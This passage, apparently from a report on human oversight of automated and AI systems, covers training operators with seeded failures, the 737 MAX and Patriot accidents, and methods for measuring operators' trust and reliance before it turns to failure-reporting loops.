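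Professional experience may not be enough for operators to notice an AI system's errors. In an experiment with doctors, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors treated a series of patients and saw whether each one recovered, so they had the evidence to discover the mistake. Viñas, one of the researchers, told DHInsights, a digital-health publication, that the doctors missed it, even in a version where patients recovered just as often without the treatment. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Operators who don't recognise a failure can't learn from it to expect others, which is why feedback was an important part of the spacecraft training.

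Medical educators are beginning to combine explanation with practice, the two methods that the spacecraft experiments compared. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a pilot published in July 2026, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot. To find out what the practice adds, educators would need to give some students the lecture alone and then test everyone on new cases that include chatbot errors.

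### How many failures to include

Seeded failures can also make operators too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on became less inclined to follow its advice, and warn that this can turn into excessive reluctance to use it. Training meant to reduce what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse would then cause what they call disuse.

The spacecraft experiments were not well suited to measuring this drawback of extra caution. In the larger one, people who had experienced an early failure checked more readings but did not take significantly longer to deal with the aid's diagnoses, so the drawback was small for them. It would be larger for the aerial-image analyst.

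In the invented test of 1,000 images, an analyst gains 400 points by knowing to check the partly hidden vehicles and loses about 2.67 points for each needless check of a clear image. If training also makes the analyst check clear images at random, the gain disappears once they check 150 of the 900, or one in six. An analyst who checks more than that would have scored higher by skipping the training and accepting every image.

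Trainers can reduce this risk by including images on which the aid is right, so that analysts also practise accepting its answers. They should also explain that the exercise contains more difficult images than ordinary work does, or analysts may conclude that the aid is wrong more often than it is.

Operators may need to experience only a few failures in training. Bahner and colleagues included two failures among ten training faults, and in the later experiment a single false diagnosis was enough to change people's checking for about two hours. These numbers come from a simulation in which a fault had clear symptoms. An analyst may need many more examples to recognise a pattern such as errors on images with long shadows, particularly because the aid gets some of those images right.

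### How long the effect lasts

Participants who received a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session reported much lower trust in it, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But their checking stayed nearly perfect throughout. Someone relying on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that the lesson had worn off while participants were still applying it.

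The experiment was too short to show whether participants would have kept checking. Two of the 22 people who saw 20 correct diagnoses after the early failure followed the final false one, compared with none of the 22 who saw only five. Fading vigilance could explain this, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, whereas their participants had a few hours.

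An organisation can measure the fading among its own staff. For example, it could train analysts on partly hidden vehicles, record how often they check such images one, three and six months later, and repeat the exercise before the rate drops too far. The right interval probably depends on how often the aid fails in ordinary work. Analysts with a more accurate aid see fewer failures, so they may need the exercise more often.

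## How aviation and air defence pass failure knowledge to operators

Airline pilots learn about failures from manuals, checklists and simulator sessions. All three depend on an analysis the manufacturer makes before the aircraft enters service, which includes assumptions about what pilots will do. Some of these assumptions were wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Tests of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had shown that it sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, but crews did not learn this in training. In 2003 they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

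### From failure analysis to checklist

A manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that a new airliner stays safe when parts of it fail. The process, which the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes, has roughly five steps:

| Step | What happens | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the failure | Engineers rate its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic | A severity class, which sets how rare the failure must be |
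| Assume a response | Engineers state what the crew will notice and do | An expected response, on which the severity class depends |
| Test the assumption | Pilots meet the failure in an engineering simulator | Evidence for the class, or a reason to change it |
| Write the procedure | The manufacturer turns the response into checklists and manual entries | Instructions for airlines and pilots |
| Train | Pilots practise the procedure | Crews who recognise the failure and respond as the analysis assumed |

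Engineers can rate a failure as less severe if they expect pilots to deal with it. A major failure is generally allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore relax the requirement by a factor of 10,000.

FAA guidance also lets engineers treat some pilot responses to failures as basic airmanship instead of writing procedures for them. Pilots may then never hear about those failures, and the safety of the design depends on an assumption that only its engineers know.

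### What MCAS did and what Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. It read the angle from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off. Pilots could bring the nose back up with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

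Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with ordinary control movements and adjust the stabiliser at once. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor.

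Boeing tested how pilots responded to the stabiliser moving in a simulator, but without the sensor fault that could cause it. In flight, a false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the one the test pilots faced, and had more than one checklist to choose from.

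Boeing's flight crew manuals did not describe MCAS. Indonesian investigators found that pilots had never learned how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

### Three flights with a false reading

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the stabiliser.

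Another crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October, with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only in part. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there.

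On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of fault just after taking off from Addis Ababa. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data also suggest that about half a minute before impact, the switches were no longer set to cutout. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Pilots already had a written description of the failure, but reading it could not prepare them for the physical effort or the other alarms.

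Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew bears. The NTSB called the Ethiopian report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB as arguing that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

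This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of Boeing. A good response might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing's safety case depended on practically every trained crew responding well and immediately. One of the three crews saved its aircraft, and the NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they show that engineers could not take the right response for granted.

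### Corrections to the aircraft and the rules

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recounts that regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and attributes the crashes partly to erroneous code hidden in the software. According to the NTSB, however, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, but in response to a false reading. Comparing the code with its specification would probably not have revealed the danger.

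Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. The system now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it never pushes the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required its pilots to complete simulator training that covered MCAS.

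The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019, all to the FAA. They asked it to:

- require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct response, and to improve designs, procedures or training where needed
- tell foreign regulators about the problem
- develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write them into its rules
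- set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first, and then require such tools.

The need for better methods was already clear in 2002, when the FAA and industry said in a joint study that nobody could evaluate how likely human error was with a particular design.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command can fail. The FAA often delegates reviews to a manufacturer's own staff. Before it delegates the review of a critical design feature, the FAA must now itself validate the assumptions about human behaviour.

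### Patriot errors that crews had not heard about

Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The US Army used it in Iraq in 2003 mainly against ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

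On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. It was a British Tornado descending to land. The crew fired, and both airmen died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, several of which concern what the crew knew:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq had.
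- The Tornado did not answer the radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as a friend. Its transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
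- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not to identify false alarms.

Crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A useful warning might have read:

> The system can label a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft is descending towards you and does not identify itself. The label may change when the aircraft turns. If time allows, ask headquarters before firing.

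Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the crew would also have needed to know how common such false alarms were. They had about one minute for any check according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. If Hawley's figure is right, the warning would have helped only if the crew had practised the response beforehand.

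John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that Patriot had already misclassified objects it tracked in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the test findings did not reach operator training or written procedures. The Army assumed operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could.

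Some people outside the Patriot crews did know about false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery who saw a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot!" The crew was lucky that someone who recognised the false alarm was nearby.

### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado incident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target before firing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under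 pressure. The new safeguard had created a new failure mode, which the people using it also needed to understand.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a somewhat different official account, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the command centre had all identified the aircraft as a missile, and each report made the crews at the other sites more confident. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because, as Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars close to each other could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Two batteries could therefore make the same mistake for the same reason, and a crew that did not know this would naturally take the second report as confirmation.

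Crews also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot crews shot down two of the coalition aircraft. By Hawley's count there were 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. That figure is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire than the rate per flight, about one in 20,000, which makes the system sound extremely reliable.

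### Disagreement about the causes

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but also blamed the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the training. Fixing any one of these might have saved the aircraft, so blaming the transponder doesn't show that the training was adequate.

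*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), presents both shootdowns as results of automation bias. Hawley also found automation bias, but traced it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires accessible evidence against the system's answer. The Tornado case fits poorly in that respect, because the battery's crew had little such evidence. The aircraft hadn't identified itself, and the battery lacked the codes and connections that might have shown it was friendly, so telling the crew to be more vigilant would not have supplied the missing evidence.

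Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon left most user feedback until development was nearly complete, when major changes were no longer practical. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. Hawley also criticises this way of developing systems, but gives training a larger role. Ding relies partly on Hawley's work, so the two accounts are not independent.

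No well-trained crew faced the same situations in 2003, so we can't tell from the shootdowns how much training would have helped. The Army's 2006 test of new software meant to correct many of the problems offers a little more evidence. Similar errors were still frequent, and the crews had again received inadequate training, so better software alone had not been enough.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. But it had not made training much longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley had come to doubt that any amount of training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but that will do little good if they lack the time or knowledge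 to use it.

### What carries over to AI

Developers of AI systems also make assumptions about operators, and they can write these down and test them as they would any other claim. They can also name the people who have to know about each failure. For the invented aerial-image aid, two entries might look like this:

| Failure | Assumed response | Test of the assumption | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
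| The aid is often wrong about partly hidden vehicles | The analyst notices the netting and checks by hand | Analysts work at their normal pace, with the aid's confidence figure on the screen | All analysts, and the commander who decides how many to assign |
| The aid answers snowy images without a warning | The analyst stops relying on it | Testers slip snowy images into an ordinary shift | All analysts, and whoever plans winter flights |

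The test should include whatever else the operator would see and have to do at the time, which Boeing's simulator sessions lacked. An analyst may easily spot netting when looking for it, but miss it in a blurred image with an urgent request waiting.

A finding can be lost if the report doesn't name who should receive it. Hawley reviewed two decades of Patriot assessments and found that people often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. A test report that recommends "operator training" should name someone to write the lesson and set a date for checking that operators have been taught it.

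Operators' knowledge also has to reach designers early enough to change the design. Ding describes an engineer on the US Navy's Aegis combat system, a veteran of earlier ships, who argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The system went into service without one. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported that an approaching aircraft was descending when it was climbing, and shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Stress and other errors contributed, so the missing display may not have been decisive.

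### What does not carry over

Engineers could have worked out from the MCAS specification how the function would respond to a sensor reading 20 degrees too high, and which other alerts the same fault would trigger. The aerial-image aid has no such specification, so its developers can learn what accompanies an error only by recording what analysts saw when the aid made one.

A certified aircraft function also stays the same until the manufacturer changes it, and any change goes through review. What pilots know about how it fails therefore stays valid until the next change. Knowledge of how a language model or an AI agent fails can go out of date much sooner, so a checklist may list failures that no longer happen and omit new ones.

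Pilots also have licences, regular simulator sessions and an employer responsible for their training. Many people who use AI at work have none of these, so a developer may know about a failure but have no reliable way to teach them about it.

Regulators are starting with the learned systems that most resemble conventional aircraft functions. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They apply to systems that learn from data and either assist people or work in a team with them, and cover both human factors and software assurance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. Freezing a system prevents unannounced changes, so evidence about its failures, and what pilots learn from that evidence, can stay valid for longer.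 But a frozen system still lacks a specification, so its manufacturer would still have to find most of the failures by testing before writing a checklist for them.

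## Measuring whether operators understand the failures

Testers can check assumptions about operators, like those Boeing made about pilots and the US Army made about Patriot crews, by including operators in realistic tests. They can ask operators how much they trust the system, record how operators respond to its right and wrong answers, or have them predict when it will fail. An operator may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

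### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See say that trust needs resolution, as well as calibration and specificity, if it is to match what the automation can do. The last column shows how an analyst using the invented aerial-image aid might lack each of the three.

| Property | Meaning | An analyst who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches the automation's capability | Thinks the aid is right 99% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time |
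| Resolution | Large differences in capability produce large differences in trust | Puts the aid's accuracy at 91% on vehicles in clear view and 81% on partly hidden ones, when the true figures are 93% and 60% |
| Specificity | Trust belongs to a particular function or part, and changes with the situation | Expects the aid to warn about snow because it usually identifies vehicles correctly |

The analyst with poor resolution would look perfectly calibrated if tested only on overall accuracy. The vehicle is partly hidden in one image in ten, so the analyst's estimates of 81% for those images and 91% for the rest average out at the correct 90%. But both estimates are above the 80% threshold for accepting an answer, so this analyst would accept every answer and lose the 400 points that checking the partly hidden vehicles would save.

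### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale in two studies of 270 people each. Participants read a short description of an AI product, such as a self-driving car, which performed well or badly in the first study and behaved with more or less integrity in the second. The better products received clearly higher trust scores. The scores, together with factors such as age and the version of the description, explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to use the product. The researchers also produced a three-statement version of the scale for studies that measure trust repeatedly.

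These results show that the scale responds to what people believe about a system. Participants only read about the products and stated their intentions, so the results don't show whether a high scorer would catch a system's errors. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, also found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias matters more when testers want to know whether one score is too high than when they compare two groups on the same scale.

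The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US government, developed a shorter questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements, such as "I understand the system's limitations", are about understanding. The other five, such as "The system performs consistently", are about performance. Studies of military-affiliated and civilian groups confirmed that the statements form these two sets, and that the scores predict other measures that theory links to trust.

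*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) then compared TOAST scores with real choices. It analysed data from 294 online participants who sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with a simulated assistant called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. Participants decided whether to let Helper do the sorting, first for one box at a time and then for four boxes at a time, with error penalties of 1 to 100 points in the second stage.

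After the first phase, trust scores had fallen among people with the less accurate Helper and held steady among people with the more accurate one. After the second phase, they had fallen in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before, possibly because participants could no longer change their minds about individual boxes. So a trust score can fall because of how people have to use a system, even when its accuracy stays the same.

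More participants sorted by hand as the penalty rose, but a person's final TOAST score did not correlate with how much the penalty changed their choices (r = −0.03). Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of the penalties may have hidden a relationship. The comparison also didn't account for how much people relied on Helper overall, because someone who always used it and someone who never did would both show no response to the penalty.

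A more basic limitation is that people rate their own understanding. An analyst who has never heard about the partly hidden vehicles can honestly agree with "I understand the system's limitations", and will score as high as one who knows about them. The US Army report *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) says it is still unclear how closely self-reported trust matches actual use of automation.

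### Which answers operators accept

Testers who know the right answers can measure reliance directly:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose two operators receive the same 100 outputs, 90 of which are right. The last row shows their scores on the analyst's scale of 4 and 16 points.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Someone who accepts everything |
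|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85 | 82 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| Points | 244 | 184 | 200 |

Both operators accept 91 outputs, so a record of how often they use the system would show no difference between them. But A accepts 60% of the errors and B accepts 90%. B scores lower than someone who accepts everything, because B catches only one error in nine checks and loses time checking eight right answers.

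An operator who accepts a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance does not always show reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore had people answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, and counted only the cases where the two answers differed. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right AI answers that people rejected.

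In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients with a simulated AI system and rated their trust in it after each one. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. A single up-to-date rating can therefore help predict what someone will do next, even if a longer questionnaire at the end of a session does not. However, the researchers could not reliably tell from people's behaviour alone whether their trust was high or low.

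Asking operators for an answer first may make them think harder than they would in ordinary work. A test that uses this method could therefore underestimate how often they accept errors on a busy day.

Testers can also count how often operators check the system, but they should ask what the operators saw as well, because some participants in the spacecraft experiments looked at the right readings without taking them in.

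For a system that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, testers can measure the time between the first sign of a failure and the operator's correct response. They should report how many operators respond in time, because the average can be within the limit even when some operators are too slow. For example, if the limit is 10 seconds and nine operators take 5 seconds while one takes 35, the average is 8 seconds, although one operator in ten responds too late.

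### Why tests need seeded failures

The figures for operators A and B come from only ten errors. The 95% confidence interval for A's over-reliance runs from about 26% to 88%, and B's runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two operators could easily be due to chance. With 100 errors, A's interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but A would have to work through about 1,000 ordinary outputs to see that many. If the system were 99% accurate, A would need to work through about 10,000.

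Testers can save time by adding seeded failures, but these raise the failure rate, which changes how operators behave. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, people with the 60% accurate Helper sorted by hand more often than those with the 90% accurate one. Suppose testers give an analyst 200 images and make the aid wrong on 100 of them. The analyst would lose an average of 6 points per image by accepting its answers, so an analyst who noticed the failure rate would check everything. The test would show almost no over-reliance, though the same analyst might accept most errors the next day, when the aid was 90% accurate again.

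Operators also learn from the test itself. In the first spacecraft experiment, people who had only heard a warning did much better at the second missed alarm than at the first. An operator's response to the first seeded failure is therefore the best indication of how they would respond in ordinary work, since later responses partly reflect what they learned during the test. Testers can collect many first responses only by testing many people.

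Spreading seeded failures over ordinary shifts can also keep the failure rate realistic. An analyst who handles 200 images a day already meets about 20 errors, so adding two a day would hardly change the rate and would provide 100 seeded failures in 50 days. But if the aid were 99.9% accurate, the analyst would normally meet one error every five days, and two seeded failures a day would make errors 11 times as frequent. Seeding one failure every five days would still double the rate, and it would take 500 days to reach 100.

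For such a reliable system, testers would do better to measure a group. Fifty analysts who each meet two seeded failures in ten working days also provide 100 results. That is enough to estimate how the group performs, but two results per analyst are too few to assess individuals. When errors are seeded during real work, software also has to remove each one after the analyst's decision and before it reaches a report.

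### Observing operators at work

Researchers can avoid artificial failures by observing operators in their ordinary jobs. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied 21 British rail signallers this way, all of whom had used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS sets routes for trains and decides which goes first when some are late. Signallers monitor it and can overrule it for a single train or section of track. ARS doesn't show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to anticipate its mistakes.

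An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. The signallers then rated 19 statements about automatic route setting (ARS). Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened more with those who intervened less at the same workstation, with almost identical traffic.

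The eight signallers who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to agree that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ in how competent they thought ARS was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, although laboratory studies had found the opposite.

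Another possible reason competence made no difference is that the signallers answered in much the same way, so their answers couldn't separate one group from another. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Those answers are also a good sign, since they show that experienced operators can trust a system in some conditions and not in others.

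The sample was small. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, the study made enough comparisons for about three differences to look significant by chance alone, although it found nine. Signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody judged whether each intervention was necessary. Signallers who rarely intervened may have known when ARS would work correctly, or they may have been complacent. To tell which, an expert would have to review the recordings and mark the moments when ARS needed correcting.

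### Predicting whether the system will be right

A more direct test of operators' mental models is to ask them to predict whether the system will get a case right, as Stringham and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. The operator sees the case, states a probability, and only then learns the result.

Testers can score these predictions with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − result)²

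where the result is 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the test of 1,000 aerial images, an analyst who says "90%" every time scores 0.090. One who says "93%" for vehicles in clear view and "60%" for partly hidden ones scores 0.080. Both are well calibrated overall, but the second has better resolution. The difference looks small because only a tenth of the vehicles are partly hidden. On those images alone, the scores are 0.33 and 0.24, so testers should report important subgroups separately.

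*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* used predictions to study how people's beliefs develop. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then learned the actual scores.

Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than people who had performed about equally well.

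The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They treated each estimated score as

f(a − d)

where a is the ability that the participant attributes to the AI and d is how difficult the participant thinks the questions are for it. The function f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. In one version of the model, the participant sees the AI as having a single general ability. In another, the participant sees a separate ability for each topic.

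The version with separate abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, so participants had noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But their estimates for the four topics stayed too close to the AI's overall average, even after feedback on all 16 sets. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved their calibration more than their resolution. A tester who compared only average estimates with average scores would miss the errors on individual topics.

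Operators may correctly predict that the aid will be wrong and still accept its answer, as people seem to have done with the fake hotel reviews. Asking "Will the aid be right here?" also reminds operators that it might be wrong, a reminder they don't get in ordinary work. Testers therefore also need to measure what operators do, preferably before asking for predictions.

### Comparing trust with the machine's performance

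Some researchers want software to detect misplaced trust while people work. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a test bed for this, built around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps.

The software kept two figures between 0 and 1. One estimated the person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted each answer and partly from their ratings. The other estimated how trustworthy the chatbot was. It rose or fell when an observer marked something good or bad about an answer, including faults that the researchers had secretly introduced. The software reported over-trust if the trust figure exceeded the trustworthiness figure by more than a set threshold, and under-trust if it fell short by more than that threshold.

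The trust figure did not change after 16 of the 25 times the chatbot's performance got worse. People may have missed many of the faults, but they may also have noticed some and thought them unimportant. Participants said they could tolerate an incomplete answer to an open-ended question but not an inaccurate one where precision mattered.

Some of the problems the test bed reported came from its own design. The trustworthiness figure started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the MMLU exam questions. Participants' starting trust averaged 0.658, so every session began with a report of under-trust before anyone had used the chatbot. The software also lowered the trustworthiness figure before the participant saw the faulty answer, so even someone who reacted at once could appear to over-trust the chatbot for one step. Overall, the test bed reported that trust was too high or too low at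 103 of the 144 steps.

Ding and colleagues present these as findings about their design, not about users in general. They want the next version to start from evidence about the task, and they suggest tasks in which some options are known to be better than others. Choosing a worse option is then a mistake regardless of how the software calculates trust. The aerial-image test already meets this condition, because testers know which vehicle each image shows.

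### What US defence testers recommend

Razin and Alexander advise military testers to combine questionnaires with measures of behaviour and physical responses, because questionnaires capture only what people are aware of. They count more than 60 published trust questionnaires and warn that their quality varies widely. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task, and longer ones suit use before and after it. Physical measures need careful interpretation. Ding and colleagues point out that a fast heartbeat may reflect stress rather than distrust.

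They also write that operational tests, which try out a system under realistic conditions, require the system's operators. Operators need enough time with the system for their trust to develop, and the system itself should record how people use it. This is an article's advice, not a binding rule, and testing offices may not follow it.

Razin and Alexander divide a system's trustworthiness into two parts. The system has to be able to achieve its users' goals when they use it correctly, and its intended operators have to be able to use it correctly. By this standard, a system is not trustworthy if its operators accept most of its dangerous errors, however accurate it is on its own.

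### Whether operators need a pass mark

A pass mark for "understanding the system" would be arbitrary, because nobody can list everything an operator should understand. A pass mark for one known failure is more practical if the failure is serious, operators can recognise the conditions in which it happens, and there is a right response.

Testers can work out such a mark from the harm an organisation will tolerate. The aid is wrong on 40% of partly hidden vehicles. If the organisation tolerates wrong reports on at most 5% of these vehicles, analysts can accept at most one in eight of the aid's errors on them, since 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that analysts meet this limit, testers need them to reject all of 23 seeded errors, or all but one of 37.

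The test also needs a limit on under-reliance, because an analyst who rejects every answer would never accept an error. One reasonable minimum is that the analyst and the aid together do better than the aid alone. Operator B would fall short of this minimum, with 184 points against the aid's 200.

Whoever is responsible for the consequences, such as a hospital, a regulator or a military commander, should set the pass mark. The developer should not, because a low mark makes the product easier to sell. Operators should help design the test, since they know what else competes for their attention during a shift.

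A pass mark may encourage operators to train for the test. Testers can reduce this problem by using new examples of each failure and running the test at a normal workload. A more serious objection is that an operator can pass without being ready for a failure nobody has found yet. A certificate should therefore list the failures it covers and expire when an update changes them.

If the machine passes and its operators fail, the organisation should first look at how many failed. If two analysts out of 30 fail, they may need more practice or different work. If 20 fail, the training, the workload or the design of the aid is the more likely cause, and blaming the analysts would not fix it. The organisation could improve the lesson, give analysts more time, or add software that detects netting and sends those images to be checked by hand. It would then have to repeat the test with analysts who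 have not seen the seeded errors.

If the analysts still fail, the organisation should stop using the aid on partly hidden vehicles, because its safety argument could not rely on the analysts' checks and the aid, at 60% accuracy, is not accurate enough alone.

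## Reporting failures, correcting them and telling operators

Even if every analyst passes a test on the known failures, the invented aerial-image aid will fail in ways nobody has found, and its developers will keep changing it. Operators are often the first to see a new failure. Their knowledge stays up to date only if their reports reach someone who can act on them and every operator then hears the outcome.

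Engineers handle failures in a closed loop. Someone reports a failure, and a team reproduces it, finds the cause, corrects it, verifies the correction, tells operators and closes the case. The US military calls this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). According to *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), a FRACAS is meant to use failure and maintenance data promptly to stop failures from recurring.

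### How Apollo resolved its problems

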